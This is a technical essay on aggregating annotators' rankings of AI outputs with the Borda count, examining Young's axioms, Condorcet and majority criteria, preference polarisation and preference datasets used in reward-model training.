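The next step splits the margins into two parts. In the first part, the margin of x over y is x's net score minus y's, divided by K. The rest is made up of cycles. In the five-annotator example, K is 3 and the net scores are 2 for A, 4 for B and −6 for C.

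| Pair | Margin | Borda part | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | (2 − 4)/3 = −2/3 | 5/3 |
| B over C | 5 | (4 + 6)/3 = 10/3 | 5/3 |
| C over A | −1 | (−6 − 2)/3 = −8/3 | 5/3 |

The last column is a cycle of strength 5/3: A leads B, B leads C and C leads A, each by 5/3. Each output leads one of the others by as much as it trails the other, so the cycle doesn't change any net score. Without the cycle, B leads A by 2/3 because B has the higher net score. A's actual lead over B is therefore 5/3 − 2/3 = 1.

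Neutrality implies that all three outputs tie in the cycle. If we rename A as B, B as C and C as A, the cycle turns into itself, so the set of winners must also stay the same. The only non-empty set of outputs that this renaming leaves unchanged is the set of all three. By consistency, adding a group in which all the outputs tie cannot change the winners of another group. We can therefore ignore the cycle, and B's lead in the Borda part decides between A and B.

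No group of annotators can have a margin of 5/3, but multiplying every margin by three removes the fractions. By consistency, three copies of the original group have the same winners as one copy. They contain nine annotators who rank ABC and six who rank BCA, with margins of 3 for A over B, 3 for A over C and 15 for B over C. Pooling the following three groups gives these margins.

| Group | Rankings | A over B | A over C | B over C | Winners |
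|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 5 ABC, 5 BCA, 5 CAB | 5 | −5 | 5 | A, B and C |
| A and B level | 4 ABC, 4 BAC | 0 | 8 | 8 | A and B |
| B favoured | 1 BAC, 1 BCA | −2 | 0 | 2 | B |
| All 25 annotators | | 3 | 3 | 15 | B |

Each entry in the last column follows from the axioms. Every output wins in the cycle, by neutrality. In the group of two, both annotators rank B first, so B wins by faithfulness and consistency.

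Swapping the names A and B leaves the group of eight unchanged, so either both outputs win or neither does. Suppose C wins in this group. Add eight annotators, four who rank the outputs CAB and four who rank them CBA. C wins alone among the added annotators, so by consistency it also wins alone among all sixteen. But the sixteen are evenly split on every pair, so by cancellation all three outputs win. This contradiction shows that C does not win in the group of eight, so A and B both do.

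B is the only output that wins in all three groups, so it is the only winner among the 25 annotators. Tripling the original five annotators gives the same margins as these 25, so B must also win among the original five. The argument doesn't use Borda scores or points for ranks. The three annotators who rank A first have to accept B as the winner if they accept the four axioms.

The general proof follows the same pattern. One sets aside the cycles, sorts the outputs by Borda score, and divides the Borda part into groups in which the top output wins, the top two tie, the top three tie, and so on. When outputs have equal scores, the groups that would separate them are omitted. Only the outputs with the highest Borda score win in every remaining group. With more than three outputs, each cycle must pass through all of them for neutrality to imply that they all tie. Young used a theorem from graph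 theory to show that such cycles are enough, while Nagahisa uses only linear algebra. Hansson and Sahlquist gave another proof in 1976 that avoids linear algebra as well.

The division into two parts is unique because the parts are orthogonal. If we list the margins as vectors, every cycle is at right angles to every set of score differences, as Brandl and Peters show. The Borda part is therefore the closest approximation to the margins, in the least-squares sense, that one score per output can give. The cycles take up a larger share of the space as the number of outputs grows. Three outputs have three margins, with two dimensions for the Borda part and one for the cycles. With nine outputs, the Borda part has eight dimensions and the cycles have twenty-eight.

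The proof's treatment of the cycle is open to objection. None of the five annotators has cyclic preferences, and neither does the majority, since A beats both rivals. The cycle appears only when one divides the margins into these two parts, yet removing it reverses A's majority over B. The proof justifies the removal by applying consistency to a hypothetical group of annotators. Someone who thinks A should win because it beats every rival will deny that a group can always be ignored when its rankings leave all the outputs tied. Copeland's rule violated consistency in this way when three annotators who formed such a group joined the five.

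The proof requires the rule to cover such imaginary groups. It derives the result for five annotators from the results for groups of eight, fifteen and twenty-five others, so it would not apply to a rule designed for one panel. Nagahisa regrets that this sets Young's theorem apart from Arrow's and from most of the field, where the set of voters is fixed. A developer who applies one procedure to thousands of prompts, with panels of different sizes, would naturally want a rule that works for any group.

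### When pairwise comparisons form a cycle

An annotator who compares outputs two at a time may not produce a ranking. They might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, particularly if the pairs appear separately. Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981), in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, allow such cycles. Each annotator compares every pair and picks one of the two. They liken this to a tournament with several rounds, where every player meets every other player once in each round. An output's Borda score is its total number of wins, and the rule returns a ranking of all the outputs. This version is closer to preference data than Young's because it allows cycles and because, like a reward model, it puts all the outputs in order.

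Neutrality and cancellation carry over with little change. Consistency now applies to each pair of outputs. If A ranks at least as high as B in two separate groups of annotators, it must also do so when the groups are pooled, and if it also ranks strictly higher in one of them, it must rank strictly higher in the pool. Faithfulness would be of little use for annotators whose choices form a cycle, because they have no first choice, so Nitzan and Rubinstein replace it with monotonicity. Suppose A ranks at least as high as B, and one annotator switches from preferring some third output over A to preferring A over that output. If nothing else changes, A must then rank strictly higher than B.

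They prove that the Borda count is the only ranking rule that satisfies these four axioms. As before, the result depends only on the margins, so it does not matter which annotator made which comparison. The five annotators made fifteen comparisons in all, and we can deal them out again like this:

- Two annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.
- One annotator ranks ABC.
- Two annotators rank BAC.

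The totals for each pair are the same as before. For instance, three annotators still prefer A to B, and all five still prefer B to C. By neutrality, A and B tie for the two annotators with cycles. They also tie, again by neutrality, for the annotator with ABC and one of those with BAC together, because swapping the names A and B exchanges those two rankings.

That leaves one annotator, whose ranking is BAC. Suppose this annotator instead preferred B to A, A to C, and C to B. These preferences form a cycle, so all three outputs would be level. Changing the last preference to B over C gives BAC, and monotonicity then puts B strictly ahead of A. By consistency, B is ahead of A for the five annotators combined.

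Nitzan and Rubinstein's own proof ends differently, and its last step, as printed, fails for this example. They say that one can always redistribute the comparisons so that, for every annotator, the output with the higher total has at least as many wins as the other. Here, B would need at least as many wins as A from each annotator. But an annotator who prefers A to B can give them equal wins only by also preferring C to A. Three annotators must prefer A to B, and only two can prefer C to A. The theorem still holds because, as above, one can balance an annotator who puts A ahead against one who puts B ahead.

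Even this version requires more comparisons than most developers collect, since every annotator has to compare every pair. If different people compare different pairs, but each pair receives the same number of comparisons, one can assemble the answers into complete sets, and every way of doing so gives the same Borda ranking. If some pairs receive more comparisons than others, an output can have many wins simply because it appeared often.

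Later theorems cover some of these cases. *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation* (Chebotarev and Shamis, 2006) surveys more than forty such results. In one of them, Young derives a version of the Borda count from pairwise comparisons alone, provided that every output appears in the same number of comparisons. Chebotarev's own method for incomplete comparisons, called generalised row sums, agrees with the Borda scores when the comparisons are complete but can differ otherwise.

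For rules that return rankings, the result also depends on how consistency is defined. Nitzan and Rubinstein apply it to each pair of outputs. In 1978 Young and Levenglick applied it to whole rankings, requiring that if two groups share some best rankings, exactly those rankings are best for the combined group. Brandl and Peters report that only Kemeny's rule satisfies this version together with neutrality, faithfulness and a stronger form of cancellation. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that agrees with as many of the annotators' pairwise preferences as possible. In the five-annotator example, the ranking ABC agrees with eleven of the fifteen preferences and BAC with ten, so Kemeny's rule puts A first.

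## Are the four axioms fair demands on a panel of annotators?

Young's theorem supports the Borda count through an argument with five premises.

1. The rule treats all outputs alike, whatever their names (neutrality).
2. If two separate groups of annotators have winners in common, exactly those outputs win in the combined group (consistency).
3. A lone annotator's first choice wins (faithfulness).
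4. If every pair of outputs is tied, all the outputs tie (cancellation).
5. The rule works on complete rankings of a fixed set of outputs for one prompt, and every annotator counts equally.

It follows that the rule must be the Borda count.

### Neutrality

Suppose B, the Borda winner in the five-annotator example, contains instructions that the developer's safety rules forbid. The developer will not want B to win, however highly the annotators rank it. But a procedure that always excludes B is not neutral. It picks A here, so if A and B swapped places in every ranking, neutrality would require it to pick B, which it cannot do.

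A defender of neutrality can reply that the axiom applies only to the step that combines the rankings, and that the developer can remove B before that step. The Borda count then compares A with C and chooses A by three points to two. The developer can tell from B's content that it breaks the rules, without a vote.

This reply works less well when safety is a matter of degree. A developer might want to keep a cautious answer unless two-thirds of the annotators prefer a fuller one. This threshold violates neutrality, which, as Merlin explains, rules out a special role for any one option, such as the status quo. Removing outputs beforehand would not have the same effect as the threshold. Neutrality is a fair demand on how a developer counts annotators' opinions, but the developer may have good reasons not to decide by those opinions alone.

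Neutrality also doesn't correct for the order in which annotators see the outputs. Suppose A and B are equally good, but one annotator in ten always picks whichever comes first. If A always comes first, it wins 55% of the comparisons, and a neutral rule has to count this as a real preference for A. Discounting A's votes would violate neutrality, because it singles out A by name. Showing the outputs in random order is better, because each then comes first about half the time and the advantage cancels out.

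### Consistency

When two batches of annotators share a winner, consistency requires that output to still win after the developer pools the batches. No output that won in only one batch may tie with it.

The first demand is easier to defend. Suppose clinicians and patients judge the same outputs separately, and both batches choose B, the clinicians because it is accurate and the patients because it is kind. The pool contains only these two batches, so if it also chooses B, neither has grounds for complaint just because the other had different reasons.

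The second demand is more open to dispute. Copeland's rule violated it when three annotators with cyclic majorities joined the original five. Someone who cares about head-to-head results could defend the resulting tie between A and B, because two of the three added annotators preferred B to A. A profile of nine annotators shows that the axiom also conflicts with always choosing the Condorcet winner.

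People's different reasons for their rankings can matter more when the rule has to rank every option. In *Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers*, Goto and Nakada (2026) imagine a town deciding whether to give a municipal office an elevator, stairs or neither. Wheelchair users put the elevator first and consider the other two options equally useless. Everyone else prefers the elevator to stairs, and stairs to nothing. The version of consistency for rankings requires the combined ranking to put stairs above nothing. But one could argue that a building that excludes wheelchair users is discriminatory, so the town should treat stairs alone as no better than doing nothing. Goto and Nakada therefore also consider a weaker axiom that allows this tie for last place.

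Young's version of consistency concerns only winners, and both groups want the elevator, so the example does not count against it. Even for full rankings, the objection relies on a principle about discrimination that the rankings do not contain. The town could apply that principle separately, as it could a safety rule. A rule that receives only rankings cannot depend on people's reasons, whether or not it is consistent.

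When the batches agree, it makes no difference whether they stand for populations of equal size. Under any scoring rule, if A scores at least as high as B in both batches, it also does so in the combined total, however the developer weights the batches.

When the batches disagree, consistency does not settle the result, and the weights matter. In the five-annotator example, A wins the Borda count if more than two-thirds of the annotators rank ABC. Only 60% do, so B wins. But if those annotators represent 70% of the people who will use the system, weighting the rankings to match makes A the winner, with an average of 1.4 points to B's 1.3.

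Consistency also preserves any bias that the batches share. If two batches each contain 60% ABC annotators and 40% BCA, both choose B, and so does the pool, even if a representative batch would have 70% ABC and choose A. Agreement between batches is therefore not evidence that either is representative.

Dai and Fleisig propose a version of consistency for reward models. It applies only if every sufficiently large group of annotators scores one output above another by more than a chosen margin. This version is easier to accept than Young's axiom but much weaker, because Young's applies whenever two groups share a winner. Young's proof relies on combining groups whose members disagree with one another, and the weaker version would often not apply to such groups.

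### Faithfulness

Few people would object to faithfulness. If one person's ranking is all the developer has to go on, there is no conflicting preference that could justify choosing any output but that person's favourite.

In the theorem, the axiom only excludes the reversed Borda count and the rule under which every output always wins. A much weaker condition would exclude both, such as requiring that a lone annotator's favourite never finish last.

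The version for full rankings is stricter, since the result must reproduce the lone annotator's whole ranking. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes every output whose Borda score is no higher than the average, violates this version. If the only annotator ranks ABC, the rule removes B and C together and ties them for last place. It still picks A as the winner, so it satisfies Young's version.

Faithfulness concerns only what to do with the profile itself. A single annotator's ranking may be a mistake, and a developer might reasonably give some weight to other people's judgements on similar prompts, even if this overrides the annotator. But those judgements are evidence from outside the profile, so using them doesn't conflict with faithfulness.

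### Cancellation

Suppose two annotators rank the outputs ABC and CBA. Cancellation requires a three-way tie. One designer might want B to win because neither annotator ranks it last, while another might want A or C because each is one annotator's favourite.

Their disagreement depends partly on how good a second choice is. Suppose each annotator gets utility 1 from their first choice, v from their second choice, B, and 0 from their last. Average utility is one half for A and C, and v for B. A designer who wants the highest average should choose B if v is above one half, and A or C if it is below. A designer who cares most about the worse-off annotator should choose B whenever v is above zero, because A and C each give one annotator a utility of 0.

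The argument for cancellation is that the rankings contain no information about v. Setting v to one half gives the step from first to second place the same weight as the step from second to last, and the rankings give no reason to weight them differently. This is a reasonable default for a developer who knows nothing else. But a lack of evidence about v is not evidence that it is one half, and a developer could ask annotators whether their preferences are strong or weak.

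*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three groups of equal size judge short, medium and long summaries, and the default favours the compromise.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that loves long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group that loves short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group that slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
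| **Average utility** | **1.33** | **1** | **1.33** |

The first two groups have opposite rankings, so under cancellation they offset each other, and the third group's slight preference decides the result. With one annotator from each group and half a point for a tie, the medium summary scores 4 points and the others 2.5 each, although two of the three groups get much less from it than from their favourite.

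The lead is much smaller in the paper's version, where annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. Annotators then answer more reliably when their preferences are strong than when they are weak, and the medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with either rival.

Shirali and colleagues find a similar pattern in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others favoured each of the four answers. When each answer counted equally as a rival to the others, the Borda count ranked first an answer that was second or third for every group. The answer with the highest average utility was "not at all likely", the Republicans' first choice. This shows only that the two methods can disagree on realistic data, because the respondents were describing their own plans rather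 than choosing an answer for everyone, and the utilities come from a statistical model.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring outputs that no group strongly objects to, and report the classic criticism that this rewards bland options over distinctive ones. Whether that is a fault depends on the prompt. An answer that everyone finds tolerable may be what the developer wants when the question is about a contested political issue, but it may be the least interesting response to a request for a poem.

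Rejecting cancellation would not by itself make A win the five-annotator example. A designer who thinks distinctive outputs deserve somewhat more credit than the Borda count gives them might make a second place worth 0.4 of a first place instead of half, and B would still win. The three annotators who want A would have to argue that a second place is worth less than a third of a first place, or that the developer should not use a scoring rule at all.

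A designer who objects only to the exact tie could also keep the Borda count and break ties in favour of the output with the fewest last places. B would then win when the rankings are ABC and CBA. This rule satisfies neutrality, consistency and faithfulness, and differs from the Borda count only when outputs tie for the highest score. Most of the practical disagreement is therefore about how much a compromise should count when there is no exact tie.

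### Polarised and scattered rankings

Cancellation also requires the rule to treat very different panels alike. For example, the rule must declare a three-way tie both when six annotators split evenly between ABC and CBA and when six annotators each give a different one of the six possible rankings.

| | Polarised: three ABC, three CBA | Scattered: one of each ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First, second and last places for A | 3, 0, 3 | 2, 2, 2 |
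| First, second and last places for B | 0, 6, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| First, second and last places for C | 3, 0, 3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Every margin | 0 | 0 |
| Borda score of each output | 6 | 6 |
| Winners by most first places | A and C | A, B and C |
| Winners by fewest last places | B | A, B and C |

In the scattered population, the three outputs have identical records, so a tie is clearly right. In the polarised one, everyone ranks B second, but half the annotators rank A first and C last, and the other half do the reverse. Cancellation requires a three-way tie here too, because it depends only on the margins.

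A defender of cancellation could reply that typical preference data would not reveal the difference between the two populations. If each annotator compares only one pair, every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so no method could tell them apart, however many annotators took part. A developer with such data would lose nothing by accepting cancellation. Halpern and colleagues note that most of the alignment methods they survey use only the share of annotators who prefer one output to the other in each pair.

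Even for a single pair, a 50–50 split has several possible explanations. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish three:

- Every annotator answers at random each time.
- Half the annotators firmly prefer each output.
- All of them consider the outputs equal, but the form makes them choose one.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that single anonymous answers fit all three equally well. Asking the same annotators again reveals a firm split, because each annotator then gives the same answer both times, and letting them say that they have no preference reveals the ties. The method assumes that an annotator's two answers are related only through their underlying preference, so it would overstate firm disagreement if people remembered their first answer and repeated it.

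The developer would have to ask each annotator about two different pairs to tell the polarised population from the scattered one. Repeating a question would not help, because everyone in both populations has a firm ranking and would give the same answer again.

### What a second comparison reveals

Suppose each annotator compares A with B and B with C. In the polarised population, B wins exactly one of the two comparisons for every annotator. In the scattered population, B wins both for a third of the annotators and loses both for another third. Each pair still splits 50–50 in both populations, but the developer can easily tell the populations apart if it records which answers came from the same person.

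With three outputs, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the share of people who hold each of the six possible rankings, provided there are enough annotators and different people compare different pairs. With four outputs, two comparisons are not enough in general. There are 24 possible rankings, so the developer has to determine 23 independent shares, but two comparisons per annotator provide at most 21 independent frequencies, one for each of the six pairs and one for each of the fifteen combinations of two pairs. The developer therefore needs more answers per person or further assumptions about people's preferences.

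In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a general result under such assumptions. They represent each output by a list of numerical features and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. People's weight vectors all have the same magnitude but may point in different directions. The outputs must also be varied enough that, for any direction, the developer can find a prompt and two responses whose features differ in that direction.

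Under these conditions, one comparison per person is enough to find the output with the highest average utility. This does not contradict Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof that comparisons alone cannot always find it, because assuming that everyone's weights have the same length makes their utilities comparable. But one comparison per person does not show how widely utilities vary, so a developer cannot tell whether an output suits everyone moderately well or delights some people and disappoints others.

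The reason is closely related to cancellation. Two people with exactly opposite weights give opposite answers to every question, so adding both to the population adds one vote to each side of every comparison, whatever they disagree about. Two answers from the same person provide more information. If one person prefers A to B and B to C, and their opposite prefers B to A and C to B, both place B in the middle. That shared feature does not cancel out when the developer averages over people.

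Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences in their model. One question per person is enough if it asks whether they strongly prefer one output, for almost any definition of "strongly", given a further assumption about the available outputs. These results describe what a developer could learn from an unlimited number of people. If each person answers only two questions, recovering finer details of the distribution may require far more people than if each answered more.

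Asking people to choose among three outputs also works in some models. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) use the same kind of weighted sum but let people answer with Bradley–Terry noise. If half the population has one set of weights and half has the opposite, people again split 50–50 on every pair. They show that the distribution of weights can be recovered from each person's single choice among three outputs, provided the outputs' features vary enough.

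Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* for utilities that follow a joint normal distribution. Pairwise comparisons cannot reveal whether people who like one output also tend to like another, but choices among three can. The small example shows why, since nobody in the polarised population picks B as the best of three, while a third of the annotators in the scattered population do.

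Developers who collect best-of-four choices or full rankings already have some of this information. They lose track of which answers came from the same person when they split rankings into separate pairwise comparisons or discard annotators' identities. Shirali and colleagues show that keeping pairs of answers from the same person linked would let a developer adjust training to come closer to maximising average utility.

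The argument that nobody could detect polarisation applies to single anonymous comparisons. Young's theorem is about complete rankings, where polarisation is plainly visible, so this defence of cancellation is weaker. A developer who has complete rankings needs a different reason to accept cancellation, such as the view that a compromise and a divisive favourite deserve equal credit. That view is defensible, but fairness to the annotators doesn't require it.

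### Premises about the panel

The axioms treat annotators equally because a margin counts each annotator once. If a clinician ranks ABC and a patient ranks CBA, cancellation requires a tie, even if the question is medical. A developer who wants the clinician to count double can enter that ranking twice before applying the Borda count. Output A then wins with four points, against three for B and two for C. The four axioms do not show whether this extra weight is fair or what the weights should be.

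The theorem also assumes that everyone ranks every output in the same fixed set. When annotators see only samples, the scores may depend on which outputs the developer sampled and who judged them, as well as on what people prefer.

Finally, the theorem applies to one prompt at a time. Dai and Fleisig instead treat each combination of a prompt and a response as an option, because a reward model has to score all of them. But annotators usually compare only responses to the same prompt, so there are no margins between responses to different prompts.

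Treating prompts separately can also hide whether the same annotators keep losing. Suppose 100 annotators choose between two outputs on each of 100 prompts, and every vote splits 60 to 40. If the same 60 people form the majority each time, they get their way on every prompt and the other 40 never do. If the majority changes so that everyone belongs to it equally often, each person gets their way on 60 prompts. The margins are the same in both cases, so a developer who applies Young's axioms to each prompt separately must choose the same outputs.

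## When annotators disagree about the best output

The Borda count always satisfies all four of Young's axioms, even when annotators favour different outputs. But it violates a group of majority axioms that Young did not include. These require the result to follow what most annotators prefer, and the Borda count sometimes rejects an output that most annotators rank first.

Three such axioms appear in recent work on reward models, including *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026). The Borda count violates all three in the five-annotator example.

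| Axiom | What it requires | In the example | Borda result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-winner axiom | An output that more than half of the annotators rank first must win | A wins | B wins |
| Condorcet consistency | An output that beats every other output head-to-head must win | A wins | B wins |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majority preferences form a ranking, the result must be that ranking | ABC | BAC |

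For the last row, A beats both rivals and all five annotators prefer B to C, so the majorities rank the outputs ABC, while the Borda scores rank them BAC. This axiom matters for reward models because they rank all the outputs. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) uses it as one of its two main tests and notes that the Borda count fails it but passes the other, unanimity.

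Condorcet consistency implies the majority-winner axiom, because every majority winner is a Condorcet winner. Pairwise majority consistency does not imply Condorcet consistency. If A beats B, C and D, but B, C and D form a cycle, the majorities do not form a ranking. Pairwise majority consistency then does not apply, but Condorcet consistency still requires A to win.

### How large a majority has to be

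Suppose a share p of the annotators rank A first out of K outputs. Each of them gives A at least one point more than any rival, B. Each of the others can give B at most K−1 points more than A, by ranking B first and A last. A is therefore certain to beat B if

p > (1 − p)(K − 1), which simplifies to p > (K − 1)/K.

With K outputs, output A is guaranteed to win the Borda count only if more than (K−1)/K of the annotators rank it first. If those annotators all rank B second, and everyone else ranks B first and A last, then B ties with A when exactly (K−1)/K of the annotators rank A first, and B wins when fewer do.

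An output is certain to win the Borda count only if the share of annotators who rank it first exceeds a threshold. With two outputs the threshold is one half, so the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. The threshold rises to two-thirds with three outputs, three-quarters with four and eight-ninths with nine, the most that the InstructGPT contractors ranked at once. Suppose ten annotators rank nine outputs, with eight points for first place, seven for second and so on down to zero for last. Eight annotators put A first and B second, and the other two put B first and A last. A gets 64 points and B gets 72, so A loses even though 80% of the annotators rank it first.

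A majority winner can also finish below second place. Suppose 51 of 100 annotators rank A first out of four outputs and the other 49 rank it last. All 100 rank D below B and C, and they split 50–50 on which of those two is better. B and C then score 199 points each, A scores 153 and D scores 49. A reward model that followed these scores would rate the majority's favourite third out of four.

These are worst cases, and small changes to the rankings can change the result. If the two dissenters in the five-annotator example had ranked BAC instead of BCA, A would have won by eight points to seven. If one of A's three supporters had ranked ACB, A and B would have tied at six. Another output can outscore a Condorcet winner with as few as five annotators when there are three outputs, and with as few as three annotators when there are four.

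### What the Borda count still guarantees

The Borda count satisfies unanimity. If every annotator prefers A to B, each gives A at least one point more than B, so A finishes ahead.

The Borda count never chooses a Condorcet loser, an output that loses every head-to-head comparison. *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules* (2025) gives a short proof. With n annotators and K outputs, the average Borda score is n(K−1)/2. Fewer than n/2 annotators prefer a Condorcet loser to each of its K−1 rivals, so its score is below average and some other output scores higher. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet winner always scores above average and so never finishes last.

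This guarantee matters to anyone who wants to help A by making second places worth less. In the five-annotator example, A wins if a second place is worth 0.3 of a first place. But suppose 18 annotators give these rankings:

- Four rank ABC and four rank ACB.
- Five rank BCA and five rank CBA.

If a second place is worth 0.3 points, A wins with 8 points, against 7.7 each for B and C. But A loses to each of them by ten to eight, and most annotators rank it last. Under the Borda count, A comes last with 16 points, against 19 each for B and C.

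*Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) cites calculations showing that other scoring rules become less likely to choose a Condorcet loser as they get closer to the Borda count. But it also proves that only the Borda count dominates another scoring rule in this respect. Moving a rule's scores part of the way towards the Borda count's equal steps may therefore avoid a Condorcet loser on some profiles and introduce one on others.

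The guarantee that the Borda count never chooses a Condorcet loser can also hold for incomplete rankings. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) considers a version that divides the points for the remaining places equally among the options a voter leaves unranked. To prove the guarantee for this version, the paper replaces each incomplete ballot with two complete ones that list the unranked options in opposite orders. This doubles every score and every margin, so the guarantee for complete rankings applies.

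However, it applies only to preferences annotators have stated. If the 18 annotators only pick their favourites, A gets eight picks and B and C get five each. A then wins under this version too, because the data do not show that ten annotators would rank it last. The same could happen with Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which records only favourites.

### Why the axioms cannot accommodate a Condorcet winner

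No change to the Borda count can make it Condorcet consistent while keeping Young's axioms. This follows from his theorem, but an example with nine annotators shows where the conflict arises.

| Group | Rankings | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six | 2 ABC, 2 BCA, 2 CAB | 4–2 | 2–4 | 4–2 |
| Other three | 2 BAC, 1 ABC | 1–2 | 3–0 | 3–0 |
| All nine | | 5–4 | 5–4 | 7–2 |

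The first six of the nine rankings form two copies of a cycle, so all three outputs tie under any neutral rule that treats annotators equally. In the other three rankings, B is the majority winner and therefore the Condorcet winner. B is the only output that wins in both groups, so consistency requires it to win alone when the groups are combined. But A beats each of its rivals by five to four across all nine rankings, so Condorcet consistency requires A to win. The Borda count chooses B, with 11 points to A's 10 and C's 6.

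Someone who wants the Condorcet winner to win has to reject consistency. Giving up cancellation or faithfulness would not help, because the argument uses neither. This profile suggests a reason to reject consistency. The first six annotators are tied overall, but they prefer A to B by four to two. Consistency requires the rule to disregard that preference when the other three join them, just as Young's proof removes the cycle from the five-annotator example.

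The majority-winner axiom conflicts with a different part of Young's list, the combination of neutrality, consistency and cancellation. Without cancellation there is no conflict, since plurality satisfies the majority-winner axiom, neutrality, consistency and faithfulness. The majority-winner axiom implies faithfulness because a lone annotator's first choice is a majority winner. A rule that satisfied the majority-winner axiom, neutrality, consistency and cancellation would therefore satisfy all of Young's axioms. It would have to be the Borda count, but the Borda count violates the majority-winner axiom.

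Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, prove that no rule can satisfy both consistency and Condorcet consistency, even if it need not be neutral. Suppose a rule chooses A, perhaps tied with others, when three annotators rank ABC, BCA and CAB. By consistency, it also chooses A, perhaps tied, if this group is doubled. Now add seven annotators, four who rank ACB and three who rank CAB. A is the Condorcet winner among these seven, so the rule must choose A alone for them and, by consistency, for all thirteen annotators. But among the thirteen, C beats A by seven to six and B by nine to four, so Condorcet consistency requires the rule to choose C. If the rule had chosen B or C for the original three annotators, adding a similar group would lead to the same contradiction.

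Their theorem also shows how limited the conflict is. If A beats every rival in two separate groups, it beats every rival in the pool as well. Choosing the Condorcet winner is therefore consistent as long as every group has one, and the trouble begins when the rule must also cover a group that doesn't. A developer who never encountered cycles or ties could respect both principles for choosing winners. (Young and Levenglick's version of consistency for whole rankings is compatible with respecting majorities.)

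### Majority support or broad acceptability

The three annotators who rank A first can point out that A would beat either rival in a direct vote. A loses the Borda count only because the other two annotators rank C between B and A, which doubles the lead each of them gives B over A.

They could do this insincerely. If their true rankings were BAC, A would win by eight points to seven, but reporting BCA makes B win by seven to six. Paid annotators usually have little reason to try this, but people taking part in a public consultation on how a model should treat a political issue might have more.

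A defender of B can reply that two of the five annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last. This matters more if everyone has to use the same model. Halpern and colleagues add that later training can magnify a small difference in scores. In an idealised version of that training, if B's score exceeds A's by 0.3, training multiplies the odds of producing B instead of A by e^(0.3β), where β measures how strongly training favours higher scores. The factor is about 1.35 when β is 1 and about 20 when β is 10. So after a narrow win for either output, the model might rarely produce the other, which strengthens the case for considering how much the losing side dislikes the winner.

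There is some evidence that the Borda count finds compromises well. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) compares voting rules by how close the statements they choose come to meeting a formal definition of common ground. The paper's preferred rule did best, followed by the Borda count. Plurality did worse than choosing a statement at random. The Borda count was also the best of the standard rules on real preference data. But someone who thinks the majority should decide would not accept closeness to common ground as the test.

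The complaint that the Borda count favours bland outputs is strongest when the winner is nobody's favourite. Suppose 51 of 100 annotators rank the outputs ABDC and 49 rank them CBDA. B wins with 200 points, against 153 for A, 147 for C and 100 for D, although a majority rank A first and no annotator ranks B first.

Rules that respect majorities can choose bland outputs too. If three annotators rank ABCD, CBDA and DBAC, nobody ranks B first, but it beats every other output two to one. B is both the Condorcet and the Borda winner. The objection specific to the Borda count is that it can choose such a compromise over an output with majority support.

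Whether that is reasonable depends on what a last place means, since an annotator may find all the outputs acceptable and still have to rank one last. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 people in Malaysia marked each of three outputs per prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more outputs were each acceptable to at least two of the three people. One of the paper's examples is the date of the country's independence, which some people may take to be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

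Chua and colleagues argue that selecting a single winner hides this support. The output in position A won on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, but people accepted B most often overall, 220 times against 212 for A and 193 for C. Some of A's advantage may come from how the study broke ties, which are common with only three people. A averaged 2.6 acceptances when it won, while B and C averaged about 2.8 when they won, as one would expect if ties tended to go to A.

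*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) finds something similar in OpenAI's CoVal dataset, which it treats as 319 elections. In 175 of them, three of the methods it tested chose only outputs that everyone approved. The case for B is weak if everyone finds A acceptable, because choosing the majority's favourite then does the minority little harm. It is much stronger if the two dissenters would find A offensive or useless. Their rankings are the same either way, so a developer who cares about broad acceptability should ask annotators directly which outputs they find acceptable instead of inferring it from which ones they rank last.

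Hitzig and colleagues, who compiled CoVal, acknowledge that methods of combining answers can favour either consensus or majority views. They write that when people are split, "any single aggregated score necessarily encodes a particular compromise".

### How often the winners differ

No published study appears to have measured how often the Borda and Condorcet winners differ when several people rank the same AI outputs, or how often their rankings produce a cycle. Many preference datasets, including PRISM, can't be used to measure either because only one annotator judged each prompt.

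Newer datasets come closer. One contains rankings from experiments with the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups deliberate. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, the dataset covers 2,710 groups of five people, with each person ranking four AI-written statements.

| Dataset | People judging the same outputs | What they report | What a researcher could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1 | Ratings | None of the majority failures |
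| Community Alignment | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Favourite out of four | How often there is a majority winner |
| CoVal | About 17 on average | Ranking of four | Majority, Condorcet and Borda winners, and cycles |
| Habermas Machine | 5 | Ranking of four | Majority, Condorcet and Borda winners, and cycles |
| Hidden Consensus | 3 | Whether each of three is acceptable | Broad acceptability only |

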